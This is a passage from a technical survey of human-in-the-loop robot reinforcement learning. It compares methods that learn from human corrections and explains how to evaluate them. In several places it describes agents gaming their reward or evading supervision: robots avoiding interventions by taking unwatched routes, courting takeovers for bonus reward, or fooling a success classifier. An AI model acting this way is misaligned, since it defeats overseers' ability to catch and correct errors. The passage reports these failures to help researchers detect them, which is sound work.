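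*UniIntervene++* instead penalises the agent that allocates control, which loses reward for calling an automated helper and for letting any one controller run for long. The robot's policy learns from the task reward alone, so it gains nothing by avoiding help. In the corridor, this would remove the robot's reason to prefer the side door, but the robot would go back to trying to cross at the doorway.

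## Learning from corrections that may be wrong

A person who takes over from a robot rejects its behaviour and offers an alternative, but the robot-arm study by Teegavarapu and colleagues showed that the alternative is often poor. Early in training, though, even a clumsy correction is usually better than what the robot would try by itself, so discarding such corrections would be wasteful.

A common compromise is to let the policy seek high action values but penalise it for departing from the human's action:

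loss = −Q(s, a) + λ × (a − human's action)²

Suppose a car's action value is −(a − 5)², so the best steering angle is 5 degrees, but the human always corrects it to 3. With λ = 1, the loss is lowest at 4 degrees. More training doesn't fix this, because the car will steer at 4 degrees even when its value estimates are exact. A smaller λ would bring the angle closer to 5, but the corrections would then guide the car less at the start of training, when its value estimates are unreliable.

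Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReF-HIL*, tested the effect of permanently penalizing a robot arm for departing from a policy learned from human data. The arm had to route two cable branches into slots. After about 70 minutes of training, the version with the penalty succeeded 45% of the time, and the human still controlled 11.3% of the steps. Without the penalty, the same system succeeded 90% of the time and needed no help. The researchers trained each version only once, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

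### Ranking the correction above the rejected action

An agent can ask less of a correction, namely that it be better than the action it replaced. Proxy Value Propagation, a method from 2023, builds this comparison into the action values. Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, adapted it to real robots. On every step that the human controls, the critic minimises:

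(Q(s, human's action) − 1)² + (Q(s, replaced action) + 1)²

When the human corrects the robot, the critic pulls the value of the human's action towards 1 and the value of the robot's own proposal towards −1. On all steps, it also pulls each action's value towards the discounted value of the best next action, as Q-learning does, but with no reward. This spreads the human's judgements to states that nobody corrected. The policy learns to choose actions with high values, and the 2025 version also trains it to copy the human's actions.

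Peng and colleagues trained a wheeled delivery robot and a four-legged robot within 15 minutes each, including about seven minutes of human supervision. In a corridor, the wheeled robot got past fixed obstacles in 85% of 20 trials and moving people in 90%. A policy trained to copy a similar amount of human driving succeeded in 50% and 45%. On the real robots, they compared their method only with copying, so these tests don't show how much the ranking of actions contributed.

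The method still assumes that the human's actions are optimal, so a poor correction gets a value of 1 just as a good one does, and there is no task reward to offset it. The values can also spread to the wrong places. In the corridor example, "back" at the doorway gets a positive value because the supervisor chose it. The short route leads to the doorway and inherits some of that value, while the long route, which nobody corrected, stays at 0. The robot would therefore walk to the doorway and then turn back.

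Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, keep the task reward and apply the comparison to the policy instead of the critic. Leaving out a term that encourages exploration, the loss is:

loss = −Q(s, a) + λ × w(s) × (distance from a to the human's action − distance from a to the replaced action)

Under the bracket, a correction acts more as a direction than as a target. Suppose the robot proposed to steer at 0 degrees and the human chose 10. Between 0 and 10, the bracket falls as the angle grows, which pushes the robot towards the human's choice. Beyond 10, the distances to both actions grow equally and the bracket stays at −10. If the best angle is 15, the robot can steer there without raising the bracket. With several action dimensions, the robot can overshoot this way only along the line from the rejected action through the human's, because moving off that line raises the bracket.

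The weight w(s) depends on whether the human's action still looks better than the one the policy would choose now:

target for w(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[Q(s, human's action) − Q(s, policy's action)]))

If the human's action is worth 0.9 and the policy's is worth 0.5, the target for the weight is 0.60. If the policy improves until its action is worth 0.9 and the human's appears to be worth 0.5, the target falls only to 0.40. The weight therefore reduces the human's influence in states with corrections but doesn't remove it. In states without corrections, training pushes the weight towards 0.

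Mo and colleagues tested the method on a real arm that had to press a bell, push a ball and move a sandbag. OHP-RL and a modified Proxy Value Propagation both pressed the bell in every attempt, but OHP-RL succeeded in 70% of attempts with the ball and 68% with the sandbag, compared with 32% and 34% for the other method. In a further sandbag test, every intervention only moved the arm away from danger, without advancing the task. OHP-RL's success rate fell from 68% to 52%, while SiLRI, which imitates corrections, fell from 66% to 30%. This supports the idea that coarse corrections are better treated as comparisons than as targets to imitate. The paper doesn't give the number of trials or operators, so the smaller differences are hard to judge.

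PHIL, the system whose operator previews the robot's plans in a headset, compares whole movements. For each pair of a rejected plan and its correction, it trains the policy on:

loss = −log σ(k × [copying loss of the rejected plan − copying loss of the correction])

The copying loss measures how badly a movement fits the policy, σ converts its input to a probability between 0 and 1, and k sets how sharp the comparison is. The pair pulls on the policy at half its maximum strength when both movements fit equally well, and at about 5% when k times the difference in their losses reaches 3. Unlike an imitation penalty, this pull fades once the policy has learned the preference. The policy also keeps copying the original demonstrations, which stops it from forgetting the rest of the task.

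The comparison can fail badly when the corrections differ in kind. Jiang and colleagues mixed two episodes of corrections made with the preview and three made without it. Plain copying did better with the mixture than with either kind alone, succeeding in 36% to 60% of attempts on the four tasks. PHIL's training succeeded in only 0% to 20%, which was worse than with either kind alone. Corrections made after an error contain recovery movements that those made before an error lack, so the pairs may have taught the policy contradictory preferences. Whatever the cause, anyone using PHIL would have to make sure the operator intervenes in the same way throughout.

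### Learning from the decision to step in

People also give information when they leave the robot alone. *MILE* can learn from this because its model of the person weighs the expected gain from stepping in against the effort:

Pr(step in | human's action a) = Φ(Q(s, a) − expected Q(s, robot's action) − c)

Φ uses the bell curve to turn the difference into a probability, and c is the effort. The person decides before seeing what the robot will do next, so the expectation comes from their mental picture of the robot.

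The formula seems to require action values, which nobody has given the robot. Korkmaz and Bıyık avoid this by assuming that the human is a softmax agent. The difference between two action values is then equal to the difference between the logarithms of the human's probabilities for those actions. The robot's policy can stand in for the human's, and a second network represents the human's picture of the robot. Training adjusts both:

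loss = 0.5 × error in predicting when the human steps in + 0.5 × error in copying what the human does

Suppose there are two actions, the human would choose the better one 80% of the time, and c is 0.5. If the human expects the robot to choose the worse action, the model gives a 71% chance that they step in. If they think there is only a 10% chance that the robot will choose the worse action, the chance that they step in drops to 30%. Not stepping in is therefore evidence that the expected action was good enough, but it is weaker evidence when stepping in takes more effort.

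In simulation, *MILE* matched or beat HG-DAgger, Sirius, RLIF and weighted copying on all four tasks after 15 episodes with interventions. But the simulated humans used *MILE*'s own formula to decide when to step in, which gave it an advantage. A test with a real person is more convincing. After four rounds of three attempts each, the robot put an eight-sided block through a tight hole 80% of the time, while the copying methods improved little. In a separate study with ten people, *MILE*'s model predicted interventions better than both a neural network trained to classify them and a rule that always predicted no intervention.

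*MILE* has no task reward, so it can't check whether the human was right. In one simulated test, it still outperformed the expert that had corrected it. A policy that learns what a noisy expert usually prefers can avoid some of the expert's random errors, but not an error the expert makes every time.

### Adjusting how closely the agent must imitate

If some corrections deserve more trust than others, the imitation penalty can vary. SiLRI, a method from 2025, models how the human acts in each state and sets a limit on how far the policy may depart from that behaviour. It is stricter where the human is consistent. In outline:

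loss = −Q(s, a) + λ(s) × (distance from the human's behaviour − distance allowed in s)

Training raises λ(s) while the policy exceeds the limit and lowers λ(s) once the policy is within the limit. A policy well inside the limit can follow its action values without a penalty.

Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *BEE*, argue that a single limit per state is too crude, because a person may be precise about one part of a movement and careless about another. When people corrected a robot arm that was plugging in a phone charger, the spread of their corrections differed about threefold between the arm's seven joints. BEE therefore predicts the human's action and its usual spread separately for each dimension, and limits this average:

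departure = average over dimensions of ((policy's action − predicted human action) / predicted spread)²

If corrections usually vary by 0.01 radians on one joint and 0.03 on another, a departure of 0.03 radians counts as 9 on the consistent joint and 1 on the variable one. The policy has to stay close to the human on the consistent joint but has more room to improve on the other.

BEE works on top of a vision-language-action model, a large robot policy that is pretrained on images, text and robot movements and follows instructions in words. The pretrained model stays fixed and proposes a movement, which a small policy learns to adjust. BEE also predicts the human's action as an adjustment to the proposed movement. When the researchers predicted corrections without using the proposal as input, the robot did worse at hanging up a snack packet than it did with no model of corrections.

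On three real tasks and one simulated one, BEE succeeded 91.2% of the time on average, compared with 38.8% for the pretrained model alone and 57.5% for RLT, which also learns from corrections but doesn't distinguish between dimensions. Zhao and colleagues ran 60 trials per task. Each method had about 20 recorded episodes of corrections and up to 70 more practice episodes. For the charging and cloth-alignment tasks, they counted only the final, most precise part.

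They also replaced the separate limits with one limit per state, as in SiLRI. This made no difference on the charging task, where the pretrained model already succeeded 90% of the time. On the snack task, where the pretrained model always failed, BEE reached 85% and the single limit did far worse. Separate limits therefore seem to matter most when the robot has a lot to learn.

Both methods treat consistency as a sign of quality. In Scherf and colleagues' experiment, the people who sorted objects by colour instead of weight were consistent but often wrong. BEE would keep the robot close to such corrections. Its estimates of consistency are also less reliable where it has few corrections, as it often will in rare and dangerous situations.

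### A bonus for going where the human went

Q-OIL does not limit how far the agent can depart from the human's behaviour. Teegavarapu and colleagues add a small bonus to the reward for every step that the human controls, so that the robot explores the places people steer it to. It is difficult to stop this bonus from making interventions themselves rewarding.

Suppose a robot arm can approach a cup carefully, which has a value of 0.7, or carelessly, in which case a person has to take over for ten steps. Without the bonus, the value of continuing from the takeover is 0.6. The bonus is 0.025 for each step the person controls, and there is no discounting. A critic that includes the bonus in its estimates adds 10 × 0.025 = 0.25 to the value of the state where the person took over. It then passes this total back to the previous step, giving the careless approach an estimated value of 0.85, compared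 with 0.7 for the careful one. The robot therefore learns to approach carelessly, which causes the person to take over.

Q-OIL prevents this with two critics, which move their estimates towards different targets:

task critic: r + γ × Q_task(s′, a′)

optimistic critic: r + bonus + γ × Q_task(s′, a′)

The policy follows the optimistic critic, but that critic takes the value of the next state from the task critic, which is trained without bonuses. The careless approach is then worth 0.6, because the robot made that move itself and got no bonus for it. Each action the person takes during the takeover still earns a bonus of 0.025, so the robot has a reason to try those actions if it reaches the same state.

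Teegavarapu and colleagues showed the effect on a grid of 20 × 20 squares. With one critic, the bonus spread to every square the agent had visited and the agent got stuck, but with two critics the agent reached the goal. On simulated robot tasks, the two-critic version worked about equally well with bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5, while the one-critic version got worse as the bonus grew.

The Q-OIL paper argues that the bonus for human actions disappears as the robot improves, because interventions become a smaller share of the stored steps. This is true of an action that the robot also takes itself. If 10 of the action's 100 stored examples came from the human, its average bonus is a tenth of the full size. But an action that only the human took keeps the whole bonus while its examples stay in the replay buffer. With a reward of 1 for success and γ = 0.99, a bonus of 0.025 could make the robot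 accept an action that adds two or three steps near the goal. Q-OIL also keeps a small, permanent imitation term, which sped up learning on the longer of two tasks with real people. Some human influence therefore remains, but it is weak.

### How much Q-OIL improves on other methods

Teegavarapu and colleagues report success rates 10 to 50% higher than those of competing methods, based on three sets of experiments that differ a good deal in size.

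Four people supervised six methods on two simulated tasks, lifting a cube and moving a can, for a total of 48 training runs. Q-OIL did best and needed the fewest interventions. HG-DAgger made some progress but copied the corrections too closely. RLIF failed to learn within the 8,000 or 12,000 steps allowed, as did HIL-SERL, the 2024 system that stores a person's corrections for off-policy learning.

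One operator supervised training on a real robot arm for three tasks: dropping a pen into a bowl, unbuttoning a shirt and inserting a peg. Q-OIL again did best, with almost 30% less human effort, though each test had only 10 to 20 episodes. The result agrees with the simulations, but because there was one operator, it can't show whether Q-OIL works equally well with different people.

The remaining experiments used simulated supervisors, which intervened when the robot's progress stalled and acted with the skill of a half-trained policy. With perfect supervisors, most methods did well and copying was competitive. Q-OIL's lead was largest with the poorest supervisors, as one would expect if its advantage came from tolerating bad corrections.

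The choice of simulated supervisor can decide which method performs best. A supervisor that reacted to single bad actions favoured HG-DAgger, and one that intervened at random favoured HIL-SERL. Only the supervisor that reacted to stalled progress produced the same ranking of the six methods as the four real people. Many earlier comparisons, including those for RLIF and MILE, used simulated supervisors that judged each moment separately, so their rankings may not hold for real people.

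### Free movement inside a fence

ReF-HIL replaces the imitation penalty with a boundary. It learns a score, H(s, a), which is high for actions close to those that people took in similar states, and a reference policy from successful human experience. An action is inside the fence if:

H(s, a) ≥ 0.9 × H(s, reference action)

Inside the fence, the robot chooses whichever action has the highest value, without a penalty for differing from the human. Outside it, the critic ignores its own estimate and uses:

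value = value of the reference action − (c + squared distance from the reference action)

Here c is the penalty for one step. If the reference action is worth 0.5, c is 0.01 and an action outside the fence is 0.3 away, that action is valued at 0.5 − (0.01 + 0.09) = 0.40. No action outside the fence can be valued above the reference action, however wrong the critic's estimate is, and the squared-distance term steers the policy back. If people pass an obstacle on both sides, the score can have two peaks, and the fence can include both sides while excluding the actions between them.

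The fence doesn't tell the robot which actions inside it are good. For that, ReF-HIL uses human experience in two further ways. It estimates the value of the reference action from successful human examples and penalises the critic only if its own estimate is lower:

penalty = max(0, value from human examples − critic's estimate)²

This gives the robot a reasonable estimate of the value of early steps before it can complete the task itself, and it can raise that estimate if the steps turn out to be worth more. The critic must also rank the robot's actions below the reference action for up to ten steps before each intervention.

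Luo, Wang and colleagues compared ReF-HIL with three other methods on five real tasks. Every method started with the same 20 demonstrations. The table gives the final success rates, measured without human help.

| Task | ReF-HIL | HG-DAgger | SiLRI | HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a T-shaped block into place | 100% | 86.7% | 55.0% | 16.7% |
| Unscrewing a bottle cap | 100% | 76.7% | 36.7% | 1.7% |
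| Fitting a gear | 95.0% | 38.3% | 10.0% | 6.7% |
| Inserting a plug | 91.7% | 5.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Routing two cable branches | 95.0% | 5.0% | 0% | 0% |

ReF-HIL took 18 to 63 minutes of active training, excluding pretraining, to first reach 90% success, depending on the task. Each figure in the table comes from 60 trials, in three batches of 20. The researchers measured variation between batches rather than between training runs, so the results don't show how often a new run would perform as well. The paper doesn't report how many people supervised the training.

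HIL-SERL probably scored very low here because training was shorter, since it did far better in its developers' own, longer runs. The table is good evidence that ReF-HIL learns faster, but not that the other methods would have stayed at these levels with longer training. The other methods' results also vary between laboratories. In tests by Mo and colleagues, HIL-SERL succeeded in 98% of attempts at pressing the bell and SiLRI in 100%.

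In tests that removed parts of ReF-HIL, the value estimates mattered more than the fence. Success on the cable task fell from 95% to 46.7% without the value estimates, and to 76.7% without the fence. On the gear task, however, removing the fence raised success from 95% to 100% and roughly halved the time taken. Luo, Wang and colleagues suggest that a fence helps little in a task that needs only small adjustments, and can hinder when the corrections are inconsistent.

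### Corrections to pretrained robot models

Vision-language-action models often perform a task reasonably well before any correction, so corrections can improve them less and wrong ones can do more damage. Q-OIL can train a small policy that adjusts such a model's movements, much as BEE does. On a two-armed robot, Q-OIL put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket in 50% of 30 trials, while a method that combined imitation with ordinary reinforcement learning never did. When the task was pouring coffee beans from a test tube, Q-OIL succeeded in 70% of trials and the other method in 30%, but each had only ten trials.

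*ROVE* deals with humanoid robots, which are especially awkward to take over because the operator wears a motion-capture suit and has to match the robot's pose, often just as the robot is about to fail. At first, even skilled operators hesitate or pull back the hand. *ROVE* therefore divides each episode into the robot's own attempt, the operator's adaptation, and the recovery. It gives every step a reward of −1 and adds a penalty of 500 at the end of the adaptation. The robot's mistake and the operator's adaptation get low values because they lead up to the penalty, while the recovery comes after it and avoids them.

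The data still contain good and bad recoveries from similar states. An ordinary critic would average their outcomes, but *ROVE* trains its critic to estimate what a good recovery could achieve. It multiplies the squared error by 0.7 when the outcome is better than the critic's estimate and by 0.3 when it is worse. If two equally common outcomes are −100 and −300, the average is −200, but *ROVE*'s estimate is −160.

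The system then calculates how much each stretch of 16 actions improved on the estimate:

advantage = rewards during the stretch + value afterwards − value before

It labels the top 30% as positive and the rest as negative, whether the human or the robot was in control. The model learns from both groups and their labels. In use, the system steers the model towards movements with the positive label, so a poor correction can serve as an example of what not to do.

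After three rounds of practice and corrections, the robot's success rate rose from 45% to 80% at erasing a whiteboard (20 trials per test) and from 56.7% to 86.7% at putting bread in a toaster (30 trials per test). HG-DAgger, which copied all the human's actions, did worse on both tasks than the model it started from, and the robot often hesitated as the operators had.

The boundary between adaptation and recovery also seems to matter. With a longer stretch of 50 actions, success on the whiteboard was 65% when the penalty came after the adaptation and 50% when it came at the start of the takeover. The difference is three trials in 20, so this is only weak evidence.

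*ROVE* also did better on average than a version of RECAP, a method from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. RECAP similarly uses a critic to label actions, but in this comparison it counted everything the human did after the adaptation as good. The two systems also trained their critics differently, so the result doesn't show how much that assumption hurt performance.

### What each method still assumes about people

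None of these methods can do without some assumption about the person who makes the corrections.

| Method | What it needs to be true | A case where it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy Value Propagation | The human's action is the best one | A tired operator makes a clumsy correction |
| OHP-RL | The correction lies in a better direction than the rejected action | The human interrupts a sound plan |
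| PHIL | Each correction is better than the plan the human kept overriding | The human holds on to the controls out of caution |
| *MILE* | The human is a noisy expert who predicts the robot accurately | The robot has changed since the human last watched it |
| SiLRI and BEE | Consistent corrections are good ones | The human has a bad habit |
| Q-OIL | Corrections lead to places worth exploring | The human keeps steering towards a dead end |
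| ReF-HIL | Good actions lie close to those people take | The best technique is one no human would use |
| *ROVE* | Some of the recoveries are good, and the end of the fumbling is recognisable | The operator never gets used to the robot |

A task reward makes some of these failures less serious. If a bad habit slows the robot down or makes it fail more often, Q-OIL and ReF-HIL can in principle detect this from the reward, although ReF-HIL can respond only within the fence. Proxy Value Propagation, MILE and PHIL have no such check, so they depend entirely on the person's judgement.

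When the reward is wrong, the check leads the agent to discount good corrections. In the corridor example, Q-OIL would add 0.025 to the value of turning back at the doorway, while crossing the varnish would still be worth 10. The robot would treat the supervisor's corrections as well-meant but poor advice and keep trying to cross. Proxy Value Propagation would teach it not to cross, because that method doesn't use the 10-point reward.

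## A complete training run, and how to test the result

The papers on Q-OIL, OHP-RL and ReF-HIL all compare their methods with HIL-SERL, which Luo, Xu and colleagues released in 2024 and revised in 2025. The HIL-SERL paper describes the whole procedure, from placing the cameras to the final tests, so it shows how the parts of such a system fit together.

### Training a robot with HIL-SERL

Suppose a robot has to push a memory card into its slot on a computer's motherboard. The researchers first train a classifier to recognize success from camera images. To collect the images, an operator steers the robot through the task and presses a button whenever the card is fully in, which labels those images as successes. About 200 successful and 1,000 unsuccessful images are usually enough, and collecting them takes around five minutes. The robot then gets a reward of 1 when the classifier detects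 success and 0 otherwise. The classifier for the memory card was 97% accurate. If the classifier keeps making a particular mistake, the operator adds examples of that mistake, because otherwise the robot could learn to hold the card so that it merely looks inserted.

The operator then records 20 to 30 demonstrations, which go into one replay buffer. A second buffer stores what happens during training. The robot practises at ten actions per second, while a separate program trains the policy on the stored steps and regularly sends the robot a new version. The operator watches and can take over with a 3D mouse at any time. Corrections go into both buffers, but the robot's own steps go only into the second.

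Every training batch takes half its steps from each buffer, which gives the human's actions a lot of weight. Suppose the first buffer holds 2,000 steps of demonstrations and 1,000 of corrections, and the second holds the same 1,000 corrections and 9,000 of the robot's own steps. The human's steps are a quarter of the total but make up 55% of an average batch. The policy doesn't have to copy the human's actions, because it learns to choose the actions that the critic scores highest.

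The operator corrects the robot often at first and less as it improves. Luo and colleagues found that the robot learned faster when the operator made specific corrections and otherwise let it explore. Training on the memory card task took 32,000 steps, or about 53 minutes of movement. With resets, stops and computation, it took 1.5 hours.

### How long takeovers inflate value estimates

Luo and colleagues warn operators against repeatedly taking over for long stretches that end in success, especially early in training, because the critic then overestimates action values and training can become unstable.

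Suppose the robot tilts the card in its gripper. The operator takes over, straightens the card and finishes the insertion in 20 steps, the last of which brings the reward of 1. With the discount factor of 0.97 used for this task, the success can carry back to the robot's mistake:

estimated value of tilting the card = 0.97²⁰ × 1 ≈ 0.54

On its own, the robot would have recovered only one time in ten. If that also took 20 steps, tilting the card is really worth about 0.05. Suppose a more careful movement would let the robot finish by itself half the time, and the reward would come 15 steps later. That movement is worth 0.5 × 0.97¹⁵ ≈ 0.32, about six times as much as the tilt. But the critic ranks the tilt higher, so training makes the robot tilt the card more often.

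In principle, the update prevents this, because it uses the estimated value of what the robot's own policy would do next. But if every stored step after a tilt comes from the operator and leads to success, the critic has no examples of the robot failing from there and has to estimate the robot's chances from the operator's results. A short correction avoids this, because if the operator only straightens the card and lets go, the robot succeeds or fails by itself and the critic learns from the outcome.

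This advice is hard to follow when the robot can do almost nothing alone. Luo and colleagues say they too began with long, infrequent takeovers and moved to shorter ones as the policy improved. They don't say how long a takeover has to be before it causes trouble.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, measured the inflation by training HIL-SERL on five robot tasks and examining successful episodes that included a takeover. While the robot was going wrong before the takeover, the critic's estimates were too high by an average of 0.019 to 0.114, depending on the task. These figures probably understate the problem, because the researchers compared the estimates with the discounted reward that followed, which includes the effect of the operator's rescue. By that measure, the estimate of 0.54 for tilting the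 card would have no error.

Their own method, PACT, lowers the critic's target in those stretches. A small model trained on the demonstrations estimates how far the task has progressed and marks where progress went backwards before a takeover. The target there becomes:

corrected target = usual target − weight × max(0, Q(robot's action) − Q(human's action))

Both action values are for the state where the human took over, and the weight is largest at the end of the marked stretch. PACT succeeded in 82.5% of attempts on average, compared with 58.0% for HIL-SERL, and the human controlled 32.3% of the training steps instead of 47.1%. On a block-insertion task, removing the correction to the critic lowered success after 30 minutes from 90% to 60%, so inflated values seem to slow learning considerably. But the formula subtracts nothing if the critic already gives the human's action the higher value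 at the takeover, even if its value for the earlier mistake is still too high.

### Results on real robots

Luo and colleagues tested HIL-SERL on one- and two-armed robots. The tasks included assembling a shelf, fitting a timing belt over pulleys, whipping a block out of a Jenga tower and flipping an object in a pan. HIL-SERL succeeded in all 100 trials of every task in the table. Its final policies also completed tasks faster than policies trained by copying people.

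| Task | Training time (hours) | Success with copying | Seconds per task, copying | Seconds per task, HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory card | 1.5 | 29% | 8.3 | 4.8 |
| Solid-state drive | 1 | 79% | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| Picking up and inserting a USB plug | 2.5 | 26% | 13.4 | 6.7 |
| Clipping a cable | 1.25 | 95% | 7.2 | 4.2 |
| Shelf, first side panel | 2 | 77% | 6.5 | 2.7 |
| Shelf, second side panel | 1.75 | 79% | 5.0 | 2.4 |
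| Shelf, top panel | 1 | 35% | 8.9 | 2.4 |
| Car dashboard | 2 | 41% | 20.3 | 8.8 |
| Handing over an object | 2.5 | 79% | 16.1 | 13.6 |
| Timing belt | 6 | 2% | 9.1 | 7.2 |
| Jenga | 1.25 | 8% | Not given | Not given |
| Flipping an object | 1 | 46% | 3.9 | 3.8 |

Copying succeeded 49.7% of the time on average. For most tasks, the copying method was HG-DAgger, with the same number of episodes as HIL-SERL and about as many interventions. The Jenga and pan tasks don't suit live corrections, so the researchers trained the copying policies on 50 demonstrations for Jenga and 200 for the pan task. When they chained the three shelf policies together, HIL-SERL assembled the whole shelf in all ten trials, and copying did so in one of ten.

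The difference in speed comes from the discount factor. At 0.97 per step, finishing ten steps (one second) earlier makes success worth 36% more. Training a policy to copy people doesn't reward it for being faster than they were.

A perfect score in 100 trials doesn't rule out occasional failures. A policy with a true success rate of 97% would get a perfect score about 5% of the time. The test conditions were also fairly narrow. For example, the memory card's starting position varied by only 4 centimetres in each horizontal direction. The researchers disturbed the robots by moving the motherboard or forcing a gripper open, and the policies often recovered, but the researchers didn't measure the recovery rate.

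### What the corrections contributed

For three tasks, Luo and colleagues also trained the system without corrections. To compensate, they gave it 200 demonstrations, about ten times the usual number.

| Training | Memory card | Car dashboard | Flipping an object |
|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations or corrections | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 200 demonstrations, no corrections | 48% | 0% | 100% |
| HIL-SERL | 100% | 100% | 100% |

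Corrections raised the success rate from 0% to 100% on the dashboard task and roughly doubled it on the memory card task. The likely reason is that demonstrations rarely include the states the robot reaches through its own mistakes. A shortage of demonstrations can't explain these gains.

The object-flipping result shows that some tasks don't need corrections. But the uncorrected run had extra demonstrations, so it is unclear whether the usual 20 would have been enough.

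Training without corrections can still take a lot of human work. The Jenga run started with 30 demonstrations and used no live corrections, but a person judged the result of every attempt and reset the tower. At 20 steps per attempt, the run's 10,000 training steps amount to about 500 attempts.

### Comparisons in other laboratories

Papers on later methods report better results than HIL-SERL on their own tasks. Besides PACT, these methods include *UniIntervene*, which averaged 88% success on five tasks, compared with 81% for HIL-SERL, and ReF-HIL, which Luo, Wang and colleagues found did far better than HIL-SERL after short training runs. In *Max-Q Selective Imitation for Human-in-the-Loop Online Robot Learning*, Wang and Wang (2026) trained a robot to pick up and insert a USB plug. Their method reached 99% success in 30 minutes, while HIL-SERL took about five hours to reach 100%.

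HIL-SERL's developers had needed only 2.5 hours for a similar USB task. Differences in robots, operators and starting positions can easily change the result, so we can't rank the newer methods from these studies. In their simulated tests, Wang and Wang also started the clock at the first saved version of the policy for every method except HIL-SERL, which makes the other methods look faster.

Wang and Wang's result also complicates the warning about long takeovers. Their critic learns directly from the total reward recorded after each action, including reward the operator earned. This would train it to give the tilted card its full inflated value of 0.54, but the method still learned quickly. They haven't yet reported the tests that would separate the effect of this critic from the rest of the method.

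### Testing without the supervisor

The success rate during training can overstate what the robot can do alone. If a robot succeeds by itself 60% of the time and the operator rescues 95% of its failures, the two together succeed 98% of the time. A factory may care about the combined rate while training continues, but measuring the robot's own ability requires a separate test without an operator.

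*Mulligan* (Ankile, Dong and colleagues, 2026) is a good example to follow. Its human-robot teams completed 98% of training episodes. To find out what the robots had learned, the researchers then ran 2,550 real-world episodes without intervention, from starting positions not used in training. They blinded the tests, which reduces the risk that evaluators' expectations affect the results.

The choice of starting positions can greatly change the result. On a simulated assembly task, HIL-SERL succeeded 94% of the time when the starting positions covered a narrow range and 2% when they covered a wide one. Another policy succeeded 86% of the time overall, but 95% of its failures came from a quarter of the starting positions. Assuming the positions were equally common, it failed about 53% of the time in that quarter and 1% elsewhere, so a test that left out that quarter would have measured about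 99% success.

A test should also include several operators, each supervising a new training run. A hundred trials of one finished policy measure that policy well, but they don't show whether another operator could train one as good. *GAINS* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the timing of interventions can vary. Two operators each watched 100 videos of robot failures five times and marked when they would step in. More than half of the interventions differed in timing by over a third of a second. For one operator, 13% differed by more than 3.3 seconds. *HIL-SERL* gives a single training time for each task, so its results can't show this kind of variation.

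### Counting the human's time

Researchers often report the intervention rate, the share of steps that the human controls. This leaves out the time the human spends watching, resetting the task and taking breaks. For five of the HIL-SERL tasks in the table, a person reset the scene between attempts, and the intervention rate doesn't include that work. *Zetta-RSR* (2026) uses a more complete measure:

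human hours = hours spent collecting demonstrations + number of supervisors × hours of supervised training

In that study, two operators worked a total of 64 hours to collect 600 demonstrations, which contained only 24 hours of recorded movement. Later, one operator supervised four robots for 7.5 hours, which is 7.5 human hours and 30 robot hours. Reporting only one of these figures would leave out either the operator's time or the robots' time. *Fleet-DAgger* (2022) divides the number of successful tasks by the human time and calls the result the return on human effort.

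Human time also matters when comparing corrections with demonstrations. At the rate in *Zetta-RSR*, an operator would need about 1.5 hours to record HIL-SERL's 200 demonstrations, about as long as the supervised training on the memory card took. The demonstrations themselves contain only 33 minutes of movement, at about ten seconds each. By this rough estimate, the comparison was fair to demonstrations, leaving aside any time spent supervising the uncorrected run.

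*AutoIntervene* (2026) compared corrections with additional full demonstrations on seven tasks. After two rounds, corrections gave better results on average, whether the operator or the system decided when to switch control. Corrections can still waste effort, because an operator who is slow to hand back control records movements the robot could already do.

A full demonstration is sometimes better than a correction alone. If a robot drops an object, a correction shows it how to pick the object up again but not how to avoid dropping it. Ankile and colleagues therefore had the operator finish the correction, return to the same starting position and demonstrate the whole task. They counted these demonstrations towards the same limit on episodes, so methods that used them didn't get extra data.

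### When the supervisor steps in less often

HIL-SERL's intervention rate fell to zero as its success rate rose. Luo and colleagues interpret this as evidence of learning, and their separate tests support that interpretation. But the rate could also fall because the supervisor is tired or has become used to the robot's mistakes, or because the agent has learned to avoid being stopped, like the simulated spacecraft that stayed away from the ground and never landed.

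A lower intervention rate can accompany worse results. In the *UniIntervene* experiments, adding a method called FA-RL to HIL-SERL reduced the intervention rate from 34.3% to 24.6%, but also reduced the success rate from 81% to 77%.

To find the cause, researchers can save the policy at regular intervals, run each version on the task without intervention, and record everything it does. Someone who doesn't know which version is which can then count the successes and the errors that should have led to an intervention. This count has to include errors outside the supervisor's usual view.

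| Why the intervention rate fell | Success without a supervisor | Errors that deserved an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| The agent learned the task | Rises | Fall everywhere |
| The supervisor became less alert | Stays the same | Stay the same |
| The agent learned to avoid being stopped | May stay the same or fall | Fall where the supervisor looks, but may rise elsewhere |

Both columns are necessary. In the corridor example, a robot that learned to use the side door would complete every delivery and never trigger an intervention. Only a count of floor damage would reveal the problem.

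If testing without a supervisor is too dangerous, researchers can at least check whether the supervisor has changed. They can mix recordings from the first hour of training with recent ones and ask the supervisor to mark each point where they would step in. A supervisor who now ignores mistakes they stopped earlier has become less alert or more tolerant. The check needs many recordings, because people's timing varies even when they watch the same video again.

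An agent can avoid interventions and still succeed at its task. In GAINS, the agent loses a point for the step before each takeover and favours actions that seem unlikely to lead to one, so its intervention rate should fall partly by design. But it also gets 10 points for completing the task, and its success rate was 22% higher than RLIF's.

### Simulated supervisors

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so researchers often use programs as supervisors. *Fleet-DAgger*, for example, measured the return on human effort using fully trained reinforcement learning agents in place of people. A program doesn't get tired, and it can use action values that no person knows. A program that intervenes exactly as one method assumes people do gives that method an advantage.

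Teegavarapu and colleagues tested whether simulated supervisors lead to the same conclusions as real ones. They started with the six algorithms that four people had supervised in simulation, and ranked them by final success rate. The six were Q-OIL, Q-OIL without its imitation term, a combination of imitation and reinforcement learning, HG-DAgger, HIL-SERL and RLIF. The researchers then repeated the comparison with three simulated supervisors. One intervened at random, as often as people did, and another reacted to bad actions. The third reacted to a lack of progress:

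Pr(takeover) = α if (value now − value k steps ago) < δ, and β otherwise

The researchers set k to 9 and δ to −0.158, values chosen to predict real people's takeovers as well as possible. With these values, this supervisor becomes more likely to step in when the robot has clearly lost ground over the last nine steps. It predicted 61% of takeovers in data not used for fitting, compared with 45% for the supervisor that reacted to bad actions, but it also predicted many takeovers that never happened.

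To compare the rankings, they used Spearman's rank correlation:

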